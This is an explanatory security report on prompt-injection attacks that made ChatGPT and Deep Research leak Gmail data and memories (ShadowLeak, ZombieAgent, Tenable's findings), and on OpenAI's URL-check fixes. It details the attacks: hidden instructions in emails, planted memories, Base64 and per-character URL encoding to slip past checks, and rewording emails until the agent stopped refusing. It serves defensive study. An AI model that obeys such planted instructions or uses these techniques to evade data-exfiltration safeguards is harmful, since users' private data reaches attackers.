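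The attacker only needs to be able to comment on the website, not control it. But the attack requires a second message from the user, so someone who reads the summary and closes the chat loses no data. The instructions would also normally be visible to the user in the summary, but Tenable found that a bug in how ChatGPT's website displayed code blocks hid part of the text from the user, though the model could still read it.

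*Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to attack, Tenable warns* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Tenable advised AI companies to isolate browsing, search and memory from one another. OpenAI had already tried to do this by keeping private data away from the model that read web pages. The isolation failed because ChatGPT treated that model's output as trustworthy, although an attacker could write part of it. Effective isolation would also have to cover that output, for example by preventing ChatGPT from acting on anything in it.

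### Memories, search results and links as ways in

Conversation injection lasts only as long as the conversation, so Tenable used SearchGPT's report to make ChatGPT save a memory containing an instruction to send out private data with every future reply. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how the same method could plant memories and steal existing ones.

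After OpenAI's fix for SpAIware, websites could still plant memories, so once Tenable found a way past url_safe, a planted memory could leak data again.

Tenable also showed that ChatGPT can reach a hostile page that the victim did not choose. *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes websites written to match a particular question, so that ChatGPT finds them when it searches for an answer. The sites showed the planted instructions only to OpenAI's software and gave other visitors, including Bing, a harmless page. In one test, Tenable set up a site about "LLM Ninjas", its nickname for its own team, and asked ChatGPT who they were. ChatGPT consulted the site and followed its instructions.

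The test used an invented subject with little or no competition in the search results, so it does not show that an attacker could get a new site in front of people asking about the news or a common illness. The danger is greater for narrow topics, such as a small company or a little-known product, and an attacker could choose one that interests a particular group.

Another vulnerability required a click, so it isn't "zero-click" as defined here. A link to ChatGPT's website could contain a prompt, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as someone opened the link. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the prompt could tell ChatGPT to summarise a hostile website, which then supplied the rest of the instructions. OpenAI responded by limiting automatic submission, using a label that browsers attach to requests showing whether they came from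 another site.

### What changed around August 2025, and what still worked on GPT-5

OpenAI changed url_safe in several steps during the summer of 2025. On 11 July it told Tenable it had improved the check as part of its response to the report about ready-written prompts. By the start of August, Rehberger had noticed that the browser no longer showed ChatGPT's requests to url_safe. Outsiders could still see whether an image appeared, but could no longer read the check's result directly.

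Looking back in 2026, Embrace The Red reported that further changes around August had stopped the attacks Rehberger presented at Black Hat Europe and in a series of posts that month. These included his Azure attacks. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had also quickly fixed the specific flaw behind AgentFlayer.

OpenAI did not publicly explain its new approach until January 2026, so outsiders again had to work out the rules. Radware later found that ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as supplied, with nothing added. Such a rule would stop both Azure attacks, because each depended on adding private data to the end of an otherwise harmless address.

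Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o, an older model, and then repeated some of it on GPT-5. In November 2025 it reported that several of its findings still worked. It published demonstrations of four complete attacks:

| Where the attacker's instructions were | What ChatGPT did | Shown on GPT-5? |
|---|---|---|
| A blog comment | Added a phishing link to its summary | Yes |
| A blog comment | Sent out private data after the user's next message | Yes |
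| A website found by search | Followed the attacker's instructions in its answer | Yes |
| A planted memory | Sent out private data with every reply | No, only on GPT-4o |

The second attack matters most here because it combined conversation injection with the Bing links to leak data from GPT-5. The search attack on GPT-5 only manipulated an answer. Tenable did not demonstrate the memory attack on GPT-5, but this does not prove that OpenAI had fixed it, since Tenable did not say whether it had tried and failed.

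Tenable also did not say exactly which flaws remained. The Hacker News (2025) and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* reported only that OpenAI had fixed some of them. Tenable's advisory on prewritten prompts records a fix. Its advisories on the Bing links, planted memories and search results do not, but they date from around March 2025, months before OpenAI's summer changes.

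Embrace The Red's account and Tenable's do not necessarily conflict. Tenable gave no dates for its GPT-5 tests, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so the tests may have come before some of the changes to url_safe. Or the changes may have stopped the Azure attacks but not the Bing one. ChatGPT used each Bing link exactly as supplied, so a rule against altering addresses would not have affected that attack.

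## How did ShadowLeak make Deep Research send out Gmail data?

ShadowLeak is an attack on Deep Research that Radware reported to OpenAI in June 2025 and made public in September, after the flaw was fixed. A single email could make the agent find personal details elsewhere in a user's Gmail account and send them to the attacker. Deep Research opened the attacker's address itself, from OpenAI's servers, so ShadowLeak did not need an image in the user's chat window or an address on a domain that url_safe trusted. The earlier attacks by Zenity, Rehberger and Tenable had needed both.

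OpenAI had foreseen this kind of theft. Its *Deep Research System Card*, a safety document from February 2025, describes an attacker who gets the agent to make a web request containing a user's API key. OpenAI wrote that it prevented this by not allowing Deep Research to construct or visit arbitrary addresses.

OpenAI also trained the model to resist planted instructions and tested it on five kinds of text attack, with about 200 samples of each. Without the extra safety training, the attacks succeeded between 1.5 and 4 per cent of the time. With it, four kinds never succeeded and the fifth succeeded once in 197 attempts. But all five were designed to change the agent's answer, for instance by making it advertise a website, rather than to steal data, so the results could not show whether the limit on addresses worked.

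### The email and the request

In Radware's test, the user had connected Gmail to Deep Research and turned on web search. The mailbox held an ordinary human resources (HR) message with an employee's full name and address, and an email from the attacker that appeared to be about a company restructuring. The attacker could hide the instructions in that email in tiny or white type, as Zenity had done.

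The user then asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check every source that might explain the process for new employees. The agent read both messages, took the name and address from the HR email, added them to a URL from the attacker's email, and opened it without asking the user.

This request suited the attacker because it made the HR email relevant and encouraged the agent to follow up on whatever it found. According to Radware's advisory, a plain request to summarise the day's emails is enough to start the attack. However, the only success rate given with the exact wording of the request came later, from OpenAI, and it is for the fuller request.

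### From refusal to a working attack

Radware's first emails failed. One told the agent to send personal details to an outside address, and the agent refused. Another presented the transfer as something the user had asked for, but the agent detected the inconsistency and refused. Other wordings also failed.

Radware says it was relatively easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get it to open a suspicious address. The agent would search the web for the address instead of visiting it. This problem doesn't arise in image attacks, because the user's browser opens the address.

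The researchers asked the agent about its abilities and learned that it had a tool for opening web pages directly. The agent also displayed some of its reasoning as it worked, which OpenAI shows so that users can follow what the agent is doing. The researchers used it to see where an attempt had failed and changed the email accordingly.

When the email named the tool, the agent sometimes tried to open the address, but the request often failed, probably because of further restrictions on suspicious sites. Those restrictions did not work consistently, so the researchers told the agent that the internet connection was causing the failures and that it should keep trying. More requests then got through, but some arrived without the personal details.

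The last change had the agent encode the details before adding them to the address, supposedly to keep them secure. Radware reports that the attack worked every time after that.

The finished email relied heavily on tactics used to defraud people. It claimed that the agent had permission, passed off the attacker's server as a compliance service, and warned that the report would be deficient if the agent skipped this step. OpenAI later used the email to show how prompt injection had come to resemble social engineering, which is manipulating people into giving up information or access. Early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article.

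### Why encoding the data worked

The researchers used Base64, a standard way of rewriting data with a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. For example, "Maria" becomes `TWFyaWE=`. Anyone can decode it without a password or key, so it gives no real protection.

According to Radware, the attack worked because the model encoded the name and address before passing the finished URL to the software that carries out the model's tool requests. The software received these details only as a string of encoded characters, so a check for readable personal data, such as a name followed by a street address, would have found nothing.

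Checking whether the agent has added anything to the URL is more reliable than checking for Base64 data, because it works without decoding the addition. A check that decoded Base64 would not have helped for long, since an attacker could tell the agent to use a different encoding or invent one.

Heise, a German technology news site, instead says in its *ShadowLeak* article (2025) that the encoding stopped the model itself from recognising the data as personal. That seems less likely, because the model had to read the name and address to encode them. If the resistance came from the model, the false security reason probably mattered more than the encoding. Both explanations are inferences from the agent's behaviour, and Radware could not inspect OpenAI's software.

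### How often did it work?

Radware reports a 100 per cent success rate "in repeated tests" but does not say how many tests it ran. If it ran five, an attack that works 80 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in all of them.

According to Radware's advisory, a simple instruction with a plain web address worked roughly half the time. Adding urgency and making the address look like an employee directory raised the rate considerably. In March 2026 OpenAI gave a figure of 50 per cent, without saying who ran the tests or how many there were.

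The two companies' figures are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's 50 per cent matches Radware's result for the simple version of the attack, but the email OpenAI published with it contains the elaborate compliance story. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable variant a day after its first report, so the figures may come from different versions. OpenAI's safeguards may also have changed between tests.

Even the lower figure would be enough for a criminal, because sending the same email to every employee at a company costs almost nothing.

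### Why company security tools miss the leak

Many companies inspect their staff's web traffic at a gateway, and run monitoring software on work computers. To see why neither would catch ShadowLeak, it helps to follow the three connections involved:

- The employee's browser sends the request to ChatGPT and later receives the report.
- OpenAI's servers fetch the emails from Gmail.
- OpenAI's servers open the attacker's address, which contains the stolen data.

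Only the first of these passes through the company's equipment, and it contains nothing suspicious. The leak would still happen if the company blocked the attacker's domain or allowed its staff to visit only approved sites.

url_safe did not help either. According to Tenable (2025), it ran when an image or link appeared in the chat, and ShadowLeak's address did not have to appear there. Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open directly. The attacker could therefore use any server, without renting Azure storage or finding a redirect on a trusted site.

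That is hard to reconcile with the limit OpenAI had described in February. OpenAI may have designed the limit for research on the public web and not extended it properly when it connected Deep Research to private mailboxes. The failed requests in Radware's tests suggest that some restriction remained, but an agent could get past it by trying again. In Microsoft's terms, that made the restriction probabilistic, although OpenAI's description had sounded deterministic.

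Radware also says that the user gets no visual cue, which is a little too strong. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, published in August 2025, shows that ChatGPT had an activity pane listing the agent's steps, including the tools it used and the data it sent them. Someone watching closely might have noticed a visit to an unfamiliar site, although the encoded details would have meant nothing to them. But Deep Research is meant to run unattended, and Radware does not report what the pane showed during its attack.

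A company that wants to investigate such a leak depends on OpenAI's records. In December 2025 OpenAI launched a Compliance Logs Platform, from which business customers can export records within minutes. At launch, the new logs covered administrators' actions, sign-ins and use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) includes a log format for apps, as OpenAI now calls connectors. For an attack like ShadowLeak, the useful record would be a list of every web address the agent opened, though it would usually reveal the theft only afterwards.

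### Were other connectors exposed?

Radware tested the attack only on Gmail, but argues that the same method would work with any connector that supplies text to Deep Research. It says an attacker could hide instructions in places such as Google Drive and SharePoint files, calendar invitations, Teams messages and GitHub pages.

The argument is plausible because the weakness was not in Gmail, and the same model read the text and the same tool opened web pages whatever the source. But services differ in how easily a stranger can add text to them. Anyone can email an employee, while posting in a company's Teams channel may require an account there. The agent might also be less likely to follow instructions in a spreadsheet than in an email, but that would have to be tested.

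In its press release, Radware (2025) cites ChatGPT's 5 million paying business users as a sign of the potential exposure. Fewer people were at risk from the attack it tested, because a victim had to use Deep Research with both Gmail and web access.

Rehberger's experiment in the Embrace The Red post supports part of the argument. He gave Deep Research access to Linear, a service for tracking software projects, and to a connector he had written, which logged everything it received. He planted instructions in Linear tickets and in his connector's description, then asked the agent for a table of open issues. The agent sent confidential information from the tickets to his connector, and combined login details from several tickets in one query.

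By accident, one ticket still contained instructions from an earlier test of a different company's agent, and Deep Research began looking for a way to post a message on Slack.

Rehberger's experiment shows that text outside Gmail could steer Deep Research and that data from one connector could leak to another. But the data went to a connector the user had added. ShadowLeak could send data to a site the user had never heard of, and Rehberger did not test whether this was possible with Linear.

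His connector also had only the two functions OpenAI allowed, one for searching and one for fetching documents. This restriction kept the agent away from tools that could change or delete data, but it could not prevent a leak, because whoever runs a search service receives the words of every query.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI said little in public about the flaw. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the report had come through the company's bug bounty programme. The spokesperson said OpenAI was continually improving its protection against prompt injection and welcomed such research, but did not explain what had gone wrong or how OpenAI had fixed it.

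Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone use the attack against real victims. But if the leak is as hard to detect as Radware says, an outside security company would be unlikely to notice such an attack.

Heise criticised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for not mentioning in July that OpenAI already had a report of a working attack on Deep Research. When OpenAI launched another product that could read email that month, Altman warned that a malicious message might cause the model to leak data. OpenAI had good reason to keep the details of the attack private until it had a fix, but it could have told users that researchers had already demonstrated the danger, which would have helped them decide whether to connect their mailboxes.

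Radware confirmed that its attack no longer worked. It also told SecurityWeek that it believed a "fairly large threat surface" remained undiscovered (*ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*).

### What would have stopped it?

Radware suggests removing invisible text, disguised characters and suspicious formatting from emails before an assistant reads them. This would remove some hidden instructions, but the attack didn't depend on hiding them, because the model reads visible text just as easily and the victim may never open the email. Radware considers this cleaning much less effective than its other recommendation, continuously monitoring the agent's behaviour.

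A monitor of this kind compares the agent's actions with the user's request and blocks any that don't fit. In principle, it could have blocked the agent just before it opened the attacker's address. But Deep Research opens addresses from OpenAI's servers, where, by Radware's own account, the customer can see nothing. A company could monitor agents it runs itself, but only OpenAI could have stopped Deep Research in time.

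The monitor would also have trouble recognizing the attack, because the user had asked about new employees and the attacker's email offered what looked like an employee directory. Even software that could interpret the request might be deceived in the same way as the agent.

Radware has a commercial interest in this recommendation. In its ShadowLeak post, Radware invites readers to join a trial of its agent-protection product, and it later cited its ChatGPT research when launching that product. The post does not report any test of monitoring against ShadowLeak.

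OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers building their own research agents, also suggests having a second model check each action, but warns that no automated filter can catch every case. Its advice to divide the work into stages is more convincing. The agent first researches the public web without access to private data, then reads the private data in a separate run with web access turned off. If an email contains an attacker's instructions, the agent might still obey them in the second run, but it would have no web tool to send anything out.

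Radware's advisory similarly recommends separate permissions for reading and acting. This would stop ShadowLeak only if opening a web page counted as acting, even though it looks like reading. People using ChatGPT could have protected themselves in much the same way by leaving web search off whenever they selected Gmail. But ChatGPT then couldn't have looked up, say, a company mentioned in an email, which is one reason to use Gmail and web search together.

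According to OpenAI's whitepaper, business customers' administrators can now also set fixed rules for what an app may do, such as searching only emails from approved senders. That rule would keep the agent from reading strangers' emails, including legitimate ones from new customers and job applicants. An attacker who had taken over an approved sender's account could still reach the agent.

OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open URLs only exactly as supplied. This rule would have stopped ShadowLeak no matter how persuasive the email was, but Radware had found a way around it by late September.

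## How did ZombieAgent get past the fix for ShadowLeak?

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as supplied. Radware found that it refused to add data to the end of an address even when told to. ZombieAgent got data out without breaking this rule, because the attacker's email listed a separate address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT opened the address for each character of the stolen data in turn. Radware's researcher Zvika Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

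### Why an unaltered address looked safe

In ShadowLeak, the agent added the victim's details to the attacker's URL, and the fix stopped it from doing so. An attacker has to write the email before seeing the victim's mailbox, so a URL copied exactly from that email should contain nothing private.

Opening a fixed address can still reveal private data to the attacker, because ChatGPT decides whether to open it and that decision can depend on the data. Suppose an email contains one fixed address and an instruction to open it only if the user has a hospital appointment this month. A visit to the address would reveal the appointment, even though the address itself contains nothing about the user. If the attacker supplies more addresses, each visit can reveal more.

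Rehberger had used this weakness in December 2023 to spell out a word with fixed image addresses, and Imperva and Schwartzman later published their own versions. OpenAI's new rule still allowed a method that outsiders had described nearly two years earlier.

### How many addresses the attacker needs

In its email, Radware instructed ChatGPT to find the sensitive information, convert it to lowercase, replace each space with a special character, and open the address for each character in order. The basic list has 37 addresses, one for each of the 26 letters, the ten digits and the character that replaces spaces.

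Requests may still arrive out of order, as Rehberger had noted in 2023, so Radware gave every character a separate address for each position. On a made-up site, ChatGPT would send "anna" by opening these addresses:

`pictures.example/a0`
`pictures.example/n1`
`pictures.example/n2`
`pictures.example/a3`

The attacker can sort the requests by number, whatever order they arrive in. The numbering also gives the two `n`s different addresses, so caching doesn't hide the repeated letter.

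To keep the order over a block of *b* characters, the attacker needs 26*b* addresses for letters and 10*b* for digits:

26*b* + 10*b* = 36*b*

For blocks of ten characters, that makes 260 + 100 = 360 addresses, or 370 with the sign for spaces. For longer text, the attacker can reuse the list for each new block or write a longer list. Sending 25 characters as a single block would take 900 addresses.

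A list of this size fits easily in an email. At about 50 characters each, 360 addresses take up roughly 18,000 characters, which a short program can generate. Imperva had less room when it planted its addresses in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which allowed only 3,000 characters. Radware notes that an attacker can put the text at the end of a long thread or in a disclaimer, where few people would read it even if it were visible.

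Three days after the first report, Radware sent OpenAI an improved version of the attack and said it worked every time. As with ShadowLeak, Radware did not publish the number of trials. The next day, Bugcrowd, which handles bug reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack, which is better evidence that it worked.

### Who was exposed

ShadowLeak affected only people who used Deep Research. Security Boulevard's *Radware Discloses ZombieAgent Technique to Compromise AI Agents* (2026) describes ZombieAgent as an attack on Deep Research too, but Radware says the attack could start when a user asked ChatGPT to do anything involving Gmail. Radware also says in its press release that ZombieAgent affected all ChatGPT models. Someone who had connected Gmail and asked an ordinary question about their messages could therefore have had data stolen.

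The attack also worked when the victim gave ChatGPT a poisoned file. In both cases the leak was service-side, like ShadowLeak.

Radware also tried a client-side version, in which the victim's browser loaded the addresses as Markdown images. Radware found it less reliable and easier to block, and gave no success rate. The ban on changing addresses had therefore left both of ChatGPT's main routes for leaks partly open.

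### How a planted memory kept the leak going

An attacker who wanted to keep receiving data had to change ChatGPT's memory, as Rehberger had done with SpAIware. By the time of Radware's tests, OpenAI had introduced two restrictions that made this harder:

- If ChatGPT used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in the same chat. An email read through the Gmail connector should therefore have been unable to plant a memory.
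- ChatGPT would not open an attacker's address that was stored in its memory.

Radware found that the restriction on connectors applied in only one direction. ChatGPT could not use a connector and then turn to its memory, but it could read its memory and then use a connector. An uploaded file could also still change the memory, apparently because reading it did not involve a connector. Radware combined these gaps as follows:

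1. The user gives ChatGPT a file containing the attacker's instructions.
2. ChatGPT saves a memory telling it to look for an email with a particular subject line whenever the user sends a message.
3. In a later chat, ChatGPT reads the memory, opens Gmail through the connector and finds the attacker's email.
4. ChatGPT follows the email's instructions and opens the fixed addresses it contains, then answers the user.

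The restriction on stored addresses did not help, because the addresses were in the email and the memory contained only an instruction to read it. An attacker could also change the instructions later by sending a new email with the same subject line. But if the user deleted the email, ChatGPT would have no instructions to read until the attacker sent another.

A second planted memory contained an instruction for ChatGPT to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. OpenAI's restriction should have prevented ChatGPT from saving anything in a chat where it had already used the Gmail connector, and Radware does not explain how the instruction would work in such a chat. The user might have to mention the information in a chat where ChatGPT had not yet opened the mailbox.

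Radware also used planted instructions to alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This attack sends nothing to the attacker, so checking web addresses could not prevent it. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026) advises users to review what ChatGPT has saved about them, which could reveal both kinds of tampering.

### Could the attack spread by itself?

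Radware's fourth finding was a way to spread the attack from one employee to that person's colleagues and business contacts. The malicious email told ChatGPT to collect addresses from recent messages in the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, with a symbol marking the end of each one. The server then sent the same email to every address.

In this demonstration, ChatGPT only supplied the addresses, and the attacker's server sent the new emails. Because the emails would not have come from the victim's account, recipients and spam filters would have had less reason to trust them. In its threat advisory, Radware also describes a compromised agent that writes and distributes new messages itself, but this is a projection that its technical report does not demonstrate.

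The same is true of what Radware (2026) calls a "worm-like campaign" in its press release. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to the next on its own. Radware showed the steps needed to pass the attack on, but did not report a test in which the attack spread through a series of mailboxes. Each new victim would have to connect Gmail to ChatGPT and ask about their mail. If each compromised mailbox supplied 20 new addresses, the attack would have to succeed with more than one recipient in 20 to keep growing. That may be possible in a company where everyone uses ChatGPT with their work email, but is unlikely among people picked at random.

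Radware's public statements also differ on whether criminals were using such attacks. In the press release, Pascal Geenens, Radware's vice president of threat intelligence, said attackers were "already exploiting" companies' inability to see what agents do. The release's legal notice classes that remark as a forward-looking statement, a term for plans and predictions that may prove wrong. Security Boulevard reported that week that Radware had not seen ZombieAgent used outside its own research.

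### OpenAI's second fix

The ban on changing addresses did not restrict where an address could come from. ChatGPT accepted an address from a stranger's email as long as it copied the address exactly, so the attacker could write the whole list.

OpenAI's next rule closed that gap. ChatGPT now automatically opens a link it finds in an email only if the exact address is in a public index or the user supplied it in the chat. Radware's 360 addresses would normally meet neither condition, since no crawler would have found them and the user had never seen them. OpenAI described the index in January 2026, six weeks after it fixed ZombieAgent, in a post that does not mention the attack. Embrace The Red adds the exception for addresses the user has typed.

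Anthropic's Claude had a similar flaw in 2026. According to Willison (2026), its tool for reading web pages could open only exact addresses that the user had entered, that Claude's search tool had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. Whoever writes a page chooses its links, and a researcher named Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links on pages it had opened. Anthropic paid no reward because it said it had already found the problem itself.

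The rule against altered addresses worked as intended in both products, but the data still got out because an attacker could supply the addresses the model chose from.

### Do such fixes treat the cause?

In its advisory, Radware describes AI companies' safeguards as largely reactive rules that look for known patterns, and says attackers can easily write instructions that comply with the rules and still do harm. It offers ZombieAgent as an example, because OpenAI had blocked the method ShadowLeak used but left the model just as likely to follow instructions in an email. Babo told reporters that the basic risk remained even after the December fix. In a remark to Dark Reading that eWeek quotes, Geenens called AI "a baby with a massive brain" that anyone can talk into misbehaving.

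Radware is right about the cause, but "patterns" is a poor description of this fix. A pattern filter looks for suspicious wording or data, so an attacker can get past it by rephrasing. The ban on changing addresses did not depend on wording, and Radware's email did not persuade ChatGPT to break it. The ban failed because it relied on a mistaken assumption about what an address can reveal. OpenAI could correct that assumption, but nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably separate instructions from data.

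Radware's recommendations, which largely repeat its advice after ShadowLeak, limit the damage or help to detect it, but they don't remove the cause either, because the model could still be manipulated. Monitoring the agent's behaviour might work better against ZombieAgent than it would have against ShadowLeak, because dozens of visits to nearly identical addresses are much more suspicious than one visit to a supposed employee directory.

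OpenAI defends its approach by comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and training won't prevent every mistake, so the employer also limits how much the worker can refund. By this standard, a fix is useful if it reduces what an attacker can take, even if the attacker can still deceive the agent.

By that standard, the ban achieved something, because ShadowLeak could send a name and home address in one request and ZombieAgent needed a request for every character. Every additional step also gives the model another chance to make a mistake or refuse. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured this kind of effect on an agent run on the researchers' own computers. Planted text made the agent send out a request about 89 per cent of the time. Splitting the secret across several requests to evade checks on each one reduced Leak@1, a measure of successful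 leaks, by 73 per cent.

That result may overstate the difficulty for a determined attacker. The researchers tested a different agent and did not use ZombieAgent's fixed addresses, and Radware says it made the attack completely reliable within three days of its first report. The attacker also has to do most of the extra work only once. After writing a list of addresses and an email that works, an attacker can send them to thousands of people, and ChatGPT makes all the additional requests.

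An attacker needs more preparation to get past the second fix, because the attacker's addresses must be in a public index before the email arrives. Embrace The Red calls this fix a significant improvement but not a complete solution, since an attacker who runs a large website or blog may already have 36 indexed pages, enough for one per letter and digit.

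## How does OpenAI's public-URL rule work, and what can still leak?

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI explained how ChatGPT decides which web addresses it may fetch without asking the user. The system relies on a crawler, a program that browses the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, OpenAI's software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's record. If it is, ChatGPT may open the page or show the image. If not, the software either prompts ChatGPT to try a different website or asks the user to confirm.

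Suppose the crawler has recorded `pictures.example/cat.png`. ChatGPT can load that picture but not `pictures.example/cat.png?name=Maria`, because that is a different address and the crawler couldn't have got Maria's name from her conversation. Encoding the name doesn't get around the rule, because the software doesn't have to detect that the name is private. The rule would have stopped the 2023 image leak, both Azure attacks and ShadowLeak, because each of them added data to an address.

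OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". The company does not promise that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions, or that a site won't try to manipulate the user. The claim also does not cover what an attacker can infer from which addresses ChatGPT opens.

### Exact addresses instead of trusted sites

OpenAI objected to a list of trusted sites because of redirects and frequent warnings. Redirects are much less dangerous under the public-URL rule. A Bing link in the crawler's record may still forward to an attacker's page, but the whole link existed before the conversation began. The attacker learns only that someone followed the link, unless the choice of link itself conveys information.

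The rule can trigger warnings about harmless pages because the crawler cannot have recorded all of them. It will usually miss private document links and articles published a few minutes ago. For these, the user may see a dialog headed "Check this link is safe", which displays the address and warns that the link may share data from the conversation. OpenAI can avoid some of these warnings by sending the agent to another page, but the answer may then rely on a worse source.

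A study by Anthropic suggests that a confirmation step may give little protection. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with a coding agent and replaced one routine permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Developers approve such requests all day, so a ChatGPT user who rarely sees a warning might read it more carefully. Even then, most people couldn't read Base64 text in an address. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it shows users the information an address would send, which would help if they see it in readable form.

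According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT also treats any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of that chat. This is Rehberger's understanding from working with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's January post doesn't mention it. The exception makes sense because someone who types a link normally wants ChatGPT to open it. But it assumes that users have read their own messages, and Samoilenko's copy-and-paste attack worked in 2023 because people often don't read the text they paste.

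### Where the check applies

In its March post OpenAI called the check Safe Url and listed the products that use it:

- In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, it covers the pages the agent opens and the bookmarks it saves.
- In Deep Research, it covers searches as well as page visits.
- Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and code, and ChatGPT apps use a similar method. They run in a sandbox, a closed environment that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

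Bookmarks are probably on the list because an agent could save a URL containing private data, and the data would leak when the user opened the bookmark weeks later.

The public-URL rule would block nearly all searches, because a search contains words the model has just chosen and would rarely match a crawler's record exactly. OpenAI also described Safe Url more broadly in March than in January, as designed to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party. The public-URL rule doesn't examine that information. OpenAI may use another test for searches, but it hasn't said what it is.

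OpenAI has since had to fix two sandbox flaws. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security company Parameter Labs escaped the sandbox around HTML previews, which apparently replaced Canvas. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a preview flaw that let chats leak.

In the Embrace The Red post, Rehberger worries that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check or may not use it in what they build. He says he has often seen this problem in his own work. It has also happened at OpenAI, whose phone and macOS apps lacked url_safe for months after the website had it. OpenAI lists products that use the check but not those that don't, so outsiders can find gaps only by testing.

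### How much a set of public pages can carry

An attacker who owns pages that the crawler has recorded can still use them as a code, with each address standing for a piece of data. According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges this in the technical paper behind the rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. He notes that an attacker could give the model a code of thousands of addresses, far more than one for each letter and digit.

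It is possible to calculate how much a larger vocabulary helps. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the attacker has *N* pages, each fetch picks out one of *N* possibilities and so carries at most

log₂ *N*

bits. To send one of *M* equally likely secrets, the attacker needs *k* fetches, where *N*^*k* is at least *M*. In other words,

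*k* ≥ log₂ *M* / log₂ *N*

A random 40-character key made of lowercase letters and digits is one of 36⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 207 bits. A six-digit login code is one of a million, or about 20 bits. The smallest possible numbers of fetches are:

| Pages in the code | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a six-digit code | Fetches for a 40-character key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 40 |
| 1,296 | 10.3 | 2 | 20 |
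| 4,096 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 11 |

Doubling the number of pages lets each fetch leak only one more bit. The attacker has to square the number of pages to halve the number of fetches, so leaking the key in 20 fetches instead of 40 takes 1,296 pages instead of 36. A long document would still take hundreds or thousands of fetches, even with a very large website.

A real attack would often need more fetches than the table shows. To send the key in 18 fetches with 4,096 pages, the model would have to treat the whole key as one number and convert it to base 4,096. Giving each pair of characters its own page is simpler, and takes 1,296 pages and 20 fetches. But if each address is about 50 characters long, listing them all takes about 65,000 characters of planted text, unless the addresses follow a pattern the model can work out. The model also has to pick the right page every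 time. Schwartzman found that the model made mistakes with a much simpler code until it ran a program to do the counting.

Many private facts contain far less information than a key. One fetch from a set of 4,096 pages can identify an employer on a list of 4,000 companies. The number of fetches needed depends on how many answers are possible, not on how long the answer is. The rule therefore protects a full mailbox much better than it protects a diagnosis or a login code. Rehberger also thinks small amounts of information are still easy to leak.

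The formula counts only which pages ChatGPT opens and in what order. A server can also observe when requests arrive, and *The Read-Only Lie* (2026), on the blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, points out that blocking leaks through web addresses doesn't block leaks through timing. Nobody has shown this working against ChatGPT, and a model has little control over how long a request takes.

Having to use public pages makes large campaigns harder. ZombieAgent's attacker could create a new list of addresses for each victim, so all visits to a given list came from one mailbox. Pages in a public index take time to prepare, and search engines and ordinary readers visit them too. In a service-side leak, every victim's requests come from OpenAI's servers, so if two leaks happened at once, the attacker couldn't tell which letters came from which victim. An attacker could give each victim a separate set of pages,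 but 1,000 victims would require 36,000 indexed pages instead of 36.

### What caching and a ban on repeat visits would add

Rehberger suggests two further restrictions. OpenAI could cache each page for a few minutes and reuse the copy if the agent requests the same URL again, or it could forbid an agent to visit the same URL twice in a session. With either restriction, an attacker would see the first request for a page but not the second. Rehberger had not checked whether OpenAI already did either.

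With 36 pages and no repeats, the attacker can learn only the order in which ChatGPT opens them. There are 36! possible orders (36 × 35 × 34 × ... × 1), or about 138 bits. That is enough for 26 random characters, so a 40-character key would no longer fit. In practice the limit would be tighter, because spelling out a word normally fails at the first repeated letter.

An attacker can avoid the problem by using a separate page for every character in every position, which takes 36 × 40 = 1,440 pages for a 40-character key. Rehberger's restrictions would therefore force the attacker to get 40 times as many pages into the index. That is substantial work for someone starting from nothing, but not for the owner of a large website. The restrictions would not protect a fact that a single visit can reveal.

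Limiting the number of fetches would do more to protect long secrets. With a limit of ten addresses per request, which Schwartzman found in ChatGPT in 2024, sending the key within one request would take about 1.7 million pages. But a six-digit code would still leak, and Deep Research needs to open more than ten pages to do its job.

### ChatGPhish: does it break the rule?

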